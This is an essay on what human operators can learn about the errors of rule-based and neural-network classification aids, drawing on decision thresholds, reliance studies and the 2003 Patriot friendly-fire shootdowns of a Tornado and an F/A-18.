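# What operators can learn about the errors of rule-based and neural-network classification aids

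## Two kinds of classification aid and what it means to rely on them well

A classification aid proposes a class for an object, such as a radar track, a sonar contact or a photograph, and a human operator decides whether to accept or override it. A good aid is right most of the time, but its errors are hard to notice because a wrong label usually looks just like a right one on the display.

Designers build classification aids in two ways. A rule-based aid follows conditions that its designers wrote down. A learned classifier, now usually a neural network, learns to map inputs to classes from data. Engineers give it labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes the conditions or can read them from the parameters as they would read a rule. This difference raises two questions: what can an operator learn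 about the errors of each kind of aid, and is that knowledge useful when making a decision?

### An invented example

An invented radar crew is on guard against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. All the figures below are also invented. The crew's rule-based aid labels a track "anti-radiation missile" when the track is fast, descends steeply, heads for the radar, and returns no friendly identification signal (the coded reply that a friendly aircraft's transponder sends automatically when a radar queries it). Real criteria have been similar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists flight profile and a missing identification reply among the grounds on which a Patriot system classed a returning jet as an anti-radiation missile.

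A second crew has a neural network that does the same job. Engineers trained it on several thousand recorded tracks, each labelled by an analyst as missile or not. It uses the same radar measurements and shows the same kind of label on the screen. Suppose, too, that it is right exactly as often as the rule.

The first crew's manual gives the aid's rules in four lines. Anyone who knows the local flying can work out from them at least one kind of aircraft the aid might misclassify, such as a friendly jet with a dead transponder descending fast towards an airfield behind the radar. The second crew has no rules to read, because their aid is a neural network. It may misclassify the same jet, but it may also have learned a pattern peculiar to the recorded tracks and misclassify aircraft that no one would have thought to worry about.

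### Mental models and the error boundary

A mental model is a set of beliefs that a person uses to predict how a system will behave. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) include both beliefs about the AI and expectations about the results of interacting with it. They stress that mental models are simplifications that let people make predictions with little mental effort. Operators will form a mental model of an aid even if nobody teaches them one.

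A person can use a mental model to answer two questions, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) phrase in *Beyond Accuracy* as "How does the system work?" and "When does the system err?" Someone may be able to answer one but not the other. An engineer could describe every layer of the second crew's network without knowing which tracks it gets wrong. A sergeant who has watched the screen for a year may know that false alarms come when the jets return, but be unable to say why. Bansal and colleagues also point out that an explanation may describe how a system works without showing when it will fail.

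They make the second question precise by defining an error boundary, a function *f* that maps each pair of an input *x* and the aid's output *h(x)* to "right" or "wrong". The decision boundary, by contrast, divides inputs by the class that the aid assigns to them. For the invented rule, the decision boundary separates the tracks that meet all four conditions from the tracks that do not. The error boundary separates the real missiles from the silent jet among the tracks labelled as missiles, and among the unlabelled tracks it picks out any missile that came in too slow or too shallow to meet the rule.

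The four lines in the manual therefore define the decision boundary completely, but they don't show the error boundary, because whether a label is right depends on what is actually flying. To find the error boundary, the crew must also know what else near this radar is fast, steep, inbound and silent. This is easy to miss because understanding the rule can seem the same as knowing when it will fail.

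The operator's side can be formalized as a function *m* that maps *x′*, the features the human can see, to "trust" or "do not trust". These may differ from the features the machine uses. A doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, which the electronic record omits, while the aid has laboratory results that the doctor has not read. A failure condition, a statement of when the aid errs, must therefore use terms the operator can observe. The invented rule errs on friendly aircraft whose transponders have failed, but the crew cannot identify those aircraft at the console because they see only that a track is silent. A condition they can check is "silent track inside the return corridor while our aircraft are due back".

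### When to accept

Suppose that accepting correct advice gains *G*, accepting wrong advice loses *L*, and overriding is worth zero. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, given everything the operator can see about the case. Accepting then has an expected worth of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero, and accepting is the better choice, when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Setting the value of overriding to zero is only a choice of baseline. *G* is how much better accepting is for the crew than overriding when the track is a missile, and *L* is how much worse accepting is than overriding when the track is a friend.

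If *G* is 1 and *L* is 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose the aid raises 100 missile alarms, of which 90 are right. Eighty of the alarms are for tracks outside the corridor that friendly aircraft use to come home, and 78 of these are real missiles, so *p* is 0.975. The other 20 are for tracks inside the corridor, and only 12 of these are missiles, so *p* is 0.6. A crew that knows this should accept every alarm outside the corridor and, lacking other evidence, override every alarm inside it.

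| What the crew does with 100 alarms | Correct decisions | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all | 90 | 50 |
| Overrides all | 10 | 0 |
| Overrides 20 at random (on average) | 74 | 40 |
| Overrides the 20 in the corridor | 86 | 70 |
| Overrides exactly the 10 wrong ones | 100 | 90 |

Knowing one failure condition raises the payoff from 50 to 70, even though the crew makes fewer correct decisions than it would by accepting everything. The crew overrides 12 real missile warnings to avoid firing on 8 friendly aircraft, which is worthwhile at these stakes. If a friendly aircraft counted for 50 instead of 4, the threshold would be about 0.98, and the crew would need further evidence before acting on any of these alarms.

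Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is likely enough to be right given the stakes, and overriding it otherwise. The payoffs that Bansal and colleagues used in an assembly-line game also imply the 0.8 threshold, since accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller version of the formula, for an operator who can also classify unaided. Working alone, the operator is right with probability *a* and spends time and effort valued at *λ*. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses *β*. Accepting the advice is then best when its chance of being right is at least *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*). For example, if *β* is 4 and the operator is right 95 per cent of the time, the threshold is 0.95 when *λ* is 0 and 0.85 when *λ* is 0.5. When solving alone is worth zero, the threshold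 reduces to *β*/(1 + *β*), which is the simple formula with *G* equal to 1. The derivation assumes that the operator is equally good at every case and can take the aid's stated confidence at face value, and neither assumption is safe for a radar crew working at night.

Much of the research uses a cruder standard that judges reliance by outcomes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines overreliance as accepting an incorrect recommendation and underreliance as rejecting a correct one. These terms are useful for naming two kinds of mistaken outcome, but they can mislead when used to judge the operator. The crew that overrode everything in the corridor "underrelied" 12 times and was right to do so given what it knew. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the outcome standard does not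 separate the difficulty of forming a correct belief about how often the aid is right from the difficulty of choosing well in a particular case. It also counts every error equally, whether the aid was slightly or vastly more trustworthy than the person's own judgement.

They address this by splitting the loss in two. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when it disagrees with the person's own initial judgement. Reliance loss is what the person loses by having that level too high or too low. Discrimination loss is what the person loses by accepting the AI on the wrong cases, with the level held fixed. The table shows a roughly similar distinction. Two crews that each override 20 alarms out of 100 rely on the aid to the same degree, but the crew that knows about the corridor ends with 70, while the crew that picks its 20 at random ends with 40, which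 is worse than if it had overridden none.

Research on automation has an older, similar distinction. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They distinguish calibration, which is how well trust matches the automation's capability, from resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in that capability. If 90 per cent of alarms are true, a crew that gives every alarm 90 per cent credence is right on average but has no resolution.

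The second failing appears to do more harm, at least in one well-known experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from participants who answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They found that participants accepted the advice somewhat too often, but that correcting this alone would have improved their results very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the machine less would therefore do little to help an operator in that position.

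### Predicting the aid and deciding with it

Experimenters have two main ways to measure what people have learned. In a prediction task, the participant sees an input and predicts the aid's output. The score is the participant's fidelity, meaning how well the predictions match the aid's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. In a decision task, the participant sees the input and the aid's advice and tries to give the correct answer.

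Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both the prediction task and the decision task with online volunteers and the same simulated aid. For each of 24 photographs of meals, the aid judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. In the prediction task, 183 people saw each photograph with the true fat content and an explanation from the aid, and said what the aid would decide. They were right 64 per cent of the time. The decision task had 102 other participants. Those working alone scored 46 per cent, those who saw the aid's advice scored 68 per cent, and those who saw advice with an explanation scored 74 per cent.

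The last figure needs to be compared with the always-accept baseline, the score of a person who assumes that the aid is always right. That baseline was 75, so the rise from 46 to 74 is almost no evidence that explanations helped anyone spot the aid's errors. The prediction task needs the same comparison. Participants knew the true fat content, so anyone who assumed that the aid would get it right would have correctly predicted 75 per cent of its outputs, well above the 64 per cent that people managed while studying the explanations.

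Results on one task also do not show how people will perform on the other. Some explanations listed the ingredients the aid recognised, and others showed similar meals. Scores on the prediction task were the same for both. In the decision task, on meals the aid got wrong, people shown similar meals answered correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people shown ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the tasks gave different results because of effort, since people must attend to the aid to do the prediction task but may skip the explanation and take the advice when making a decision.

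Where people can do the task unaided, the baseline should also take their unaided performance into account. Guo and colleagues use the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the human, and compare it with the best score an ideal decision-maker could reach by choosing between the two on each case. When they applied this method to an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, participants did worse than the fixed policy under every kind of explanation. Even the ideal decision-maker barely beat it, because the AI was so much better than the people that their judgement could add almost nothing. The experiment therefore could not have shown any explanation to be useful. Steyvers and Kumar question why a human should be involved, legal and ethical reasons aside, if always following a more accurate AI is enough to improve on human performance.

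Some researchers also record the participant's answer before the advice appears. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes one measure that uses these initial answers, the share of wrong ones that people change to match correct advice. This excludes cases in which the person had already reached the aid's answer. Whatever the measure, the baseline should be scored by the consequences of the decisions. If only correct decisions were counted, the crew that knew about the corridor would have scored 86, below the 90 of a crew that accepted all the aid's advice.

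### The argument against the learned classifier

With these definitions one can state a fairly strong case against counting on operators to catch a neural network's mistakes.

1. A rule-based aid errs under conditions that an operator can state.
2. Operators who know these conditions rely on the aid better.
3. A learned classifier's errors fall under no such conditions.
4. Explanations do not make up the difference.

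Therefore the operators of a learned classifier cannot tell, case by case, when to override it.

The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. Premises 1 and 2 supply the contrast by holding that things go better with rule-based aids. Premise 1 is less obvious than it looks, because the written rule fixes only the decision boundary and someone has to work out the rest. Premise 2 is a claim about people, and a crew could know the condition well and still fail to apply it when they have only a minute.

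Premise 3 has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that nobody wrote down the conditions under which a neural network errs. This is true almost by definition, but such conditions may still exist. If the second crew's network were wrong about most silent tracks in the corridor, that would be a failure condition just like the rule's, and someone could find it by testing and put it in the manual. The strong reading is that no condition short enough to teach and visible to the operator picks out the errors. The argument needs this reading, which could be true of one network and false of another. Premise 4 likewise covers several different things that designers show to users, and it could hold for some and fail for others.

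The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone, because an operator who knows nothing about the aid may still catch an error by checking the object. In the example, a radio call to the pilot would identify the silent jet. The argument is strongest when there is no time for the call, or when the operator has no independent way to classify the object. The crew with the network could then still compare the network's overall record with the threshold, 0.9 against 0.8 in the example, and accept every alarm. Its ability to override the network would add nothing, and it would collect 50 where the crew that knew about the corridor collected 70.

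## Failure conditions of rule-based aids: the Patriot case

Premise 1 is that a rule-based aid errs under conditions that an operator can state, and premise 2 is that operators who know these conditions rely on the aid better. Both should be easiest to defend for an aid like Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, because it classifies tracks by criteria that people wrote. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, however, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classed as missiles. Someone with a map and a description of the criteria could have predicted the first error, but the second fits premise 1 much less well.

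### From the rule to a card

Operators can find the invented rule's false alarms by taking its four clauses (fast, steep, inbound and silent) one at a time and asking what else in the local sky satisfies each.

The speed clause excludes helicopters and most transport aircraft but includes every fighter. Fighters descend steeply when they attack and when they land in a war zone. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) describes the combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until just before the approach and then dives for the runway. Such a jet heads for the radar if the battery sits between the jet and the runway. An aircraft appears silent if its transponder has failed or if nobody has loaded the codes that the battery needs to query it.

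A friendly fighter with a failed transponder, diving towards an airfield behind the radar, therefore meets all four clauses, and the aid will label it a missile every time. Cases where the rule misses a missile are even easier to find, because the missile only has to fail one clause.

A designer who foresees this false alarm might still dismiss it as too rare to matter by wrongly assuming that the rule's clauses are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 friendly track in 5 is fast, 1 in 10 descends steeply, 1 in 10 heads for the radar and 1 in 200 has a silent transponder. Multiplying these gives 1 track in 100,000. But a jet diving over the battery towards its runway almost certainly meets the first three conditions together, so only its transponder can keep it from being labelled a missile. Its chance of being mislabelled is therefore about 1 in 200, which is 500 times the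 designer's figure.

The crew cannot see a dead transponder, so the warning has to use things that they can see or look up. It would fit on a card:

When a Patriot system raises a missile alarm on a track that sends no transponder reply, the track may be a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder if it is inside the return corridor and friendly aircraft are due back. The operator should then hold fire, watch for the track to level off, and check with battalion.

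A person can write this failure condition without waiting for an accident, but they need to know where the airfield is, how pilots approach it and when they are due back, as well as the rule itself. Premise 1 is therefore true of the invented aid, provided that whoever states the condition has both the manual and the flying programme.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot missile struck the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing him and his navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence summary of the RAF board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards them. They queried the track for identification, got no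 reply and fired in self-defence. The board found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

The Tornado closely matched the jet on the card. The board concluded that the aircraft's flight profile met the anti-radiation-missile criteria as it began its descent towards the base, and that a transponder reply would have prevented the classification. The published summary gives no speeds or angles, so outsiders cannot work through the full derivation for the real rule, but it does explain why a landing jet met the criteria. They were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and matched to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

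Written criteria that are too broad are fairly simple to tighten. McCarthy, who analysed the accident in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand, through the system's tabular displays, if battalion headquarters had told them to. But each tightened clause adds another way for a real missile to go unrecognised, so McCarthy warns against criteria that are too narrow as well as too broad.

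Identification failed because of problems with both the aircraft and the battery. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit warning may not have shown this fault. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but its Mode 1 codes had never been loaded, so a single fault on the aircraft was enough to stop the battery from identifying it as friendly.

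The rules of engagement gave no separate protection. Patriot already used the lack of a reply as one of the characteristics for identifying hostile missiles, so a crew that took it as confirmation of the label would have been counting the same fact twice. Fourteen months after the shootdown, Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft without working identification equipment from being classified as an anti-radiation missile.

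The board's findings suggest that the card's first instruction might have saved the aircraft. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. But instructors taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms.

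The card's second instruction, to ask battalion, would probably have been useless. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy judges that the relay was too slow for such a decision.

The sources also differ on how long the crew had. The board gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking soldiers' abilities and training into account when it develops equipment.) A crew could watch whether the track levelled off if they had a minute, but in 10 seconds they could hardly read the card and would have to have memorised the condition and recognise it at once.

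It is also hard to say who could have written the card. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return, and the board noted that it might have taken a different route if those procedures had been written with the Patriot batteries in mind. McCarthy finds that the air and land commands coordinated poorly despite having liaison staff at each other's headquarters. The approach procedures belonged to one organisation and the missile criteria to another, so each could have understood its own documents perfectly and still missed the failure condition, which lay where the two overlapped.

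### The F/A-18

Later in the campaign, a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The fullest account of how this happened is by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the human side of both accidents.

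Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a crew that does nothing has in effect accepted the classification. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode's logic to Safeguard, an earlier system the Army built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly jets.

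After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Patriot then displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning for them to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted target, found no missile there, and homed on the F/A-18.

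Two separate things went wrong, and the classification rule explains neither very well. The first error was in the measurements. Nothing in Hawley's account suggests that the system misapplied its criteria. It received data that resembled those from a ballistic missile and labelled them accordingly. Someone who had memorised every criterion would know which data Patriot classifies as a ballistic missile, but not that interference could produce such data. To learn that, engineers would have to operate the radars in realistic conditions and see what tracks appeared. They might well find a condition that crews could learn, but they would find it by testing, which is also how one would look for a neural network's errors.

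A crew that doubts a track will naturally ask whether another battery has it too. Agreement should raise the crew's confidence if the reports are independent, because two radars seldom make the same mistake by chance. If each report multiplies the odds of a real missile by 100, two independent reports multiply them by 10,000. But the second report adds almost nothing if the same interference reaches both radars, or if the second battery is only displaying a track that the first one sent it. A crew that treats such reports as independent will overstate the odds about a hundredfold.

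In a networked system, software has to decide which reports from different radars belong to the same object. The software also makes errors in this step, called track correlation. During a later test of updated Patriot software, Hawley and his colleagues still saw dropped and wrongly correlated tracks too often. An operator cannot work out these errors from the definition of a missile either.

The second failure at the battalion came from the interaction of two rules. A launcher on standby does not fire, and in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at whatever the system has classed as a ballistic missile. Together, these rules turn the order "bring your launchers to ready" into an order to shoot. Hawley says that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment what returning the launchers to ready would do.

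Both rules are short and readable, and someone at a desk can see within seconds what they do together. But a system with just ten two-way settings has 45 pairs of settings and 1,024 possible states, and no training course covers all 1,024. In that respect, an operator may find a set of interacting rules as hard to predict as a neural network. An engineer is better off with the rules, because he or she can trace the result for any state that someone thinks to ask about and explain it in the operator's terms. Once traced, this interaction also fits on a card: "In automatic, ready means fire." But the commanders introduced the standby procedure only after the Tornado accident, so a card written before the war might not have included this interaction.

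An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. If the board was right, though, the evidence was about that particular track, and an alert operator might have used it with any kind of aid, without knowing how the aid worked.

### What testers knew and crews did not

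Operators may never learn of a failure condition that others can describe. A series of operational tests before the war had indicated that Patriot's automated engagement logic misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, the developers did not fully correct the problem in software, and operator training and tactical procedures did not cover it. Users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with ballistic or anti-radiation missiles.

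The identification equipment had a similar history. According to McCarthy's summary, a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and that no one had produced a robust fix. So before the war began, the Army had seen both of the problems that combined in the Tornado accident, misclassified tracks and unreliable replies.

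Hawley attributes the silence partly to bureaucracy. When an operational test exposes an equipment fault, the programme manager has to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. If the fault is in training, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible but cannot require them to respond. Test teams therefore tended to record human errors as training problems to deal with later, and most were never dealt with. The developers had also assumed that operators would compensate for known classification errors, but nobody had tested this.

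Crews had some reason to trust Patriot. It had come out of the 1991 Gulf War with a high reputation for stopping Iraqi Scud missiles, although critics disputed this. In 2003 its US units made 11 engagements, of which nine (82 per cent) were successful interceptions of ballistic missiles. Ten of the 11 targets had been classified as ballistic missiles, and nine of those classifications were correct. The only target classified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, and these figures cover only engagements, so they leave out any warnings that crews ignored. Still, Patriot's record against ballistic missiles gave crews no evidence of how reliably it identified anti-radiation missiles.

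The system's surroundings had also changed. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and more than 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre, which gave the system millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. An error with a one-in-a-million chance per observation would probably occur several times. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft at 4,000 to 1 and concluded that such an environment did not call for a mostly automatic system. The share of a rule's alarms that are true can fall steeply because more friendly aircraft are flying, even if the rule stays the same.

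### What the crews needed to learn

Hawley thought Patriot crews had learned procedures when they needed judgement; he did not conclude that the Army should have given them better cards. The Army's own inquiry criticised their training as "rote drills", and he argues that such training produces crews who, like the software, cope with expected cases but fail in unusual or ambiguous ones. Since the operator is there to handle the unusual cases, a crew trained this way adds very little. Hawley says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

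Hawley says crews should instead have learned, first, to accept that the system can be wrong. They also need to learn from experience when to trust it and when to look harder, rather than trusting it equally in every situation. Finally, they need to understand how its control logic determines what it does next, which the tactical director either didn't know or couldn't recall in time. Hawley thinks learning all this takes long hands-on practice with difficult cases, and that the Army's courses were too short for it.

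Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, argue that adding the two accidents to the simulator is not enough, because the events of 2003 are samples from a larger class of anomalies and the next war will produce others. They take up the Defense Science Board's recommendation that training include surprises the crew has not been briefed on. The aim is for operators to expect the system to be right most of the time and still recognise when something is wrong. They admit that the balance between blind faith and wholesale mistrust is delicate, and that commanders should not underestimate how hard it is to teach.

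The US Navy had reached a similar view after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Hawley and Mares, more than ten years of Navy research found that decisions depend mainly on situation awareness, meaning an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Marginally skilled operators could not achieve it no matter how good their equipment was.

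Hawley's view conflicts with the idea of the card, because a card covers errors that somebody has foreseen and he is mostly worried about the rest. But "expect surprises" is weak advice for someone with a minute to decide, because it does not identify which alarms to doubt. A specific warning would have been most useful in a case like the Tornado's, where the error followed from the criteria and the local flying, and waiting a little would probably have exposed it. The false ballistic missile is a better argument for Hawley's broader training. A sensible training course would teach the known conditions first and then test crews on cases the card does not cover.

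Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003. Instructors encouraged trainees to query the system and showed them how to check its classifications. He considers the most important change to be the acceptance that the system is not always right. However, the courses were not much longer, and operators still moved to other posts before they became fully proficient.

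The later test of updated software, which the Army had developed partly to correct the faults of 2003, again produced simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. Hawley attributes this partly to poor preparation of the test crews, who completed their training events without reaching the required performance. In 2017 he was still reporting similar incidents in tests, particularly when crews met unscripted situations they had not trained for. This is roughly what one would expect if trainees had learned about particular accidents better than they had learned the general skill of doubting the machine.

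These reports don't show how much the new training helped. Hawley was an insider who had warned the Army about automatic mode as early as 1992, and his evidence consists of observation, interviews and test reports. He doesn't compare similar crews with and without the new instruction. The change that most clearly reduced the risk had little to do with learning. After the second accident, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles during that campaign. Permission often takes longer to obtain than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so the restriction would have been dangerous if Iraq had had more missiles to fire.

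### Telling people why an aid errs

Experiments can provide evidence on premise 2 that the accident reports cannot, because researchers can give some people an explanation of an aid's errors and see what they do with it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Participants looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

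At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when it did not deserve the extra trust.

This is a problem for premise 2, because people who understood the source of the errors reportedly became more accepting of the advice, not more selective about it. A plausible reading is that people take an unexplained mistake as a sign that the whole machine is broken, but treat an explained one as an exception. The explanation would then restore trust in the aid whether or not the aid deserves it.

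Whether this would help the invented radar crew depends on how accurate the aid is and how they already use it. A correct acceptance earns them 1 and a wrong one loses 4. Suppose that a few false alarms have made them distrust the aid so much that they override every alarm, for a payoff of 0. An explanation that restores their trust, so that they accept all 100 alarms, raises their payoff to 50 if 90 of the alarms are right but lowers it to −50 if only 70 are. It could also harm the crew that had learned to override the 20 alarms in the corridor. If reassurance led them to accept those too, their payoff would fall from 70 to 50.

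The experiment doesn't refute premise 2, because explaining why an aid errs is different from telling people when it errs. "Transponders sometimes fail" is a true account of the invented rule's worst error, but it gives the crew no reason to doubt one silent track more than another. The card gives them a reason because it specifies a place and a time. The students were also looking at slides, without the pressure or stakes an air-defence crew faces, and people accountable for a pilot's death might respond differently to the same explanation.

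Even so, the finding does not let us assume that operators who understand an aid better will rely on it more appropriately. If an instructor explains the aid's weaknesses and the class then uses it with more confidence, the class's reliance on it may have improved or worsened. Finding out requires separate scores for cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong. If teaching a failure condition works, operators should override the aid more often where the condition applies and accept its advice about as often as before elsewhere.

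## What makes an error pattern learnable

The Patriot cards are short because the errors behind them have simple descriptions: a silent track, a corridor, a time of day. An equally accurate aid could make errors too complex to describe on a card. Operators without a card have to work out the pattern from the errors they happen to see. Bansal and colleagues, who defined the error boundary, also tested which boundaries people can learn this way. They describe two properties of the boundary, parsimony and stochasticity, and one property of the task, dimensionality.

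### Parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality

An error boundary is parsimonious if it has a short description. Bansal and colleagues use the example of a hospital classifier that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. It might err under this condition, where ∧ means "and":

(age = young ∧ blood pressure = low)

Or it might err under this one, where ∨ means "or":

(age = old ∧ blood pressure = high) ∨ (age = young ∧ blood pressure = low)

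A literal pairs a feature with a value, such as "age = young", and literals joined by "and" form a conjunction. The short boundary has one conjunction and the long one has two.

The long boundary is harder to discover than its length suggests. Suppose the four combinations of age and blood pressure are equally common. With the short boundary, a doctor who tracks only age will notice that the classifier is wrong about half the young patients and none of the old ones, and so will learn part of the pattern. With the long boundary, the classifier is wrong about half of each age group and half of each blood pressure group, so the doctor gets no clue without considering both features together.

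An error boundary is stochastic to the extent that its condition fails to separate errors from successes. Two numbers describe this: the chance of error when the condition is not met and the chance when it is. If a classifier is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, the pair is (0, 1) and the boundary is not stochastic. If it gets one in ten of those young patients right, the pair is (0, 0.9) and the boundary is partly stochastic.

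Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why an error pattern can be hard to learn. A learning algorithm may misclassify some cases near its decision boundary to keep the model simple. The machine may use features that the person cannot see, so that cases which differ for the machine look identical to the person. Or the outcome may depend on factors that the model lacks data on or does not fully capture.

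A written rule's errors can also look random if operators cannot see the feature that causes them. The invented radar crew cannot see which aircraft have dead transponders, so they use the return corridor instead to predict which alarms are wrong. Outside the corridor 2 of the 80 alarms are wrong, and inside it 8 of the 20 are, which makes this a (0.025, 0.4) condition. How stochastic an error boundary is therefore depends partly on what the operator's console shows.

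Dimensionality is the number of features that define each case. More features mean more possible error patterns. If every feature has two values and an operator knows only that the errors follow one conjunction of two literals, there are 12 candidate patterns with three features, 84 with seven and 760 with 20. If the errors follow two such conjunctions, there are 66, 3,486 and 288,420 possible pairs, respectively.

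### Learning Marvin's errors

In the experiments, online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it, earning 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but paid nothing. The game generated the rule for defects at random, and workers were not supposed to learn it. They could score well only by learning when Marvin erred. They saw the result immediately after each choice.

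Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition, at about 20 dollars an hour, and discarded the data of the worst-performing quarter to remove spam. This is a reasonable precaution with online workers, but some of the excluded workers may have tried hard and failed to learn, so the results probably overstate how well a typical worker does.

On average, workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) reprints one worker's log, which shows uneven progress. The objects varied in size, colour and shape, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker accepted bad advice on a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and learned to override small red circles. She then began overriding red circles in general. She accepted bad advice on small blue circles three times before she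 learned to override those too. After that she accepted Marvin's advice on another small red circle, lost again, and finally concluded that Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. The log's rounds are numbered up to 100, and most of her mistakes came before about round 45.

The belief "small red circles" was too narrow, while "red circles" wrongly included large red circles and excluded small blue ones. A perfect reasoner who knew that the errors followed one combination of two features would have needed to see only two errors. An error on a small red circle leaves three candidates (small and red, small and circular, or red and circular), and an error on a small blue circle eliminates the two that include red, leaving only small and circular. But nobody had told the worker the pattern's form, so she could not rule out separate rules for red and blue circles.

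Bansal and colleagues then compared error boundaries made of one conjunction with boundaries made of two conjunctions. Each conjunction had two literals. Workers scored higher with one conjunction. The researchers gave different workers equivalent boundaries, such as "red and square" or "blue and circle", so that an eye-catching feature would not decide the result. They also varied the number of visible features from two to seven, and scores generally fell as the number rose.

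One result fits parsimony less well. When the number of features stayed the same, adding literals to a single conjunction raised scores, although it makes the boundary more complex by the researchers' own definition. They explain that the errors become more specific. With six features and six literals, only one exact kind of object causes an error, and a person can remember that object without working out a rule. The errors may also have become rarer. If all combinations of two-valued features are equally common, two literals cover one object in four and six cover one in 64, so a person who accepted everything would rarely be wrong. This suggests that a card describing one narrow situation in detail may be easier to learn than one briefly describing two unrelated situations.

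There are few other experiments of this kind. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a paper on mental models in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. Researchers can more easily vary the number of errors. In the experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people could use an AI to draw diagrams, and the AI made errors 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, so people seem to have reacted mainly to how often the AI failed. The paper leaves the learnability of the pattern to future work.

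### Errors on both sides of the line

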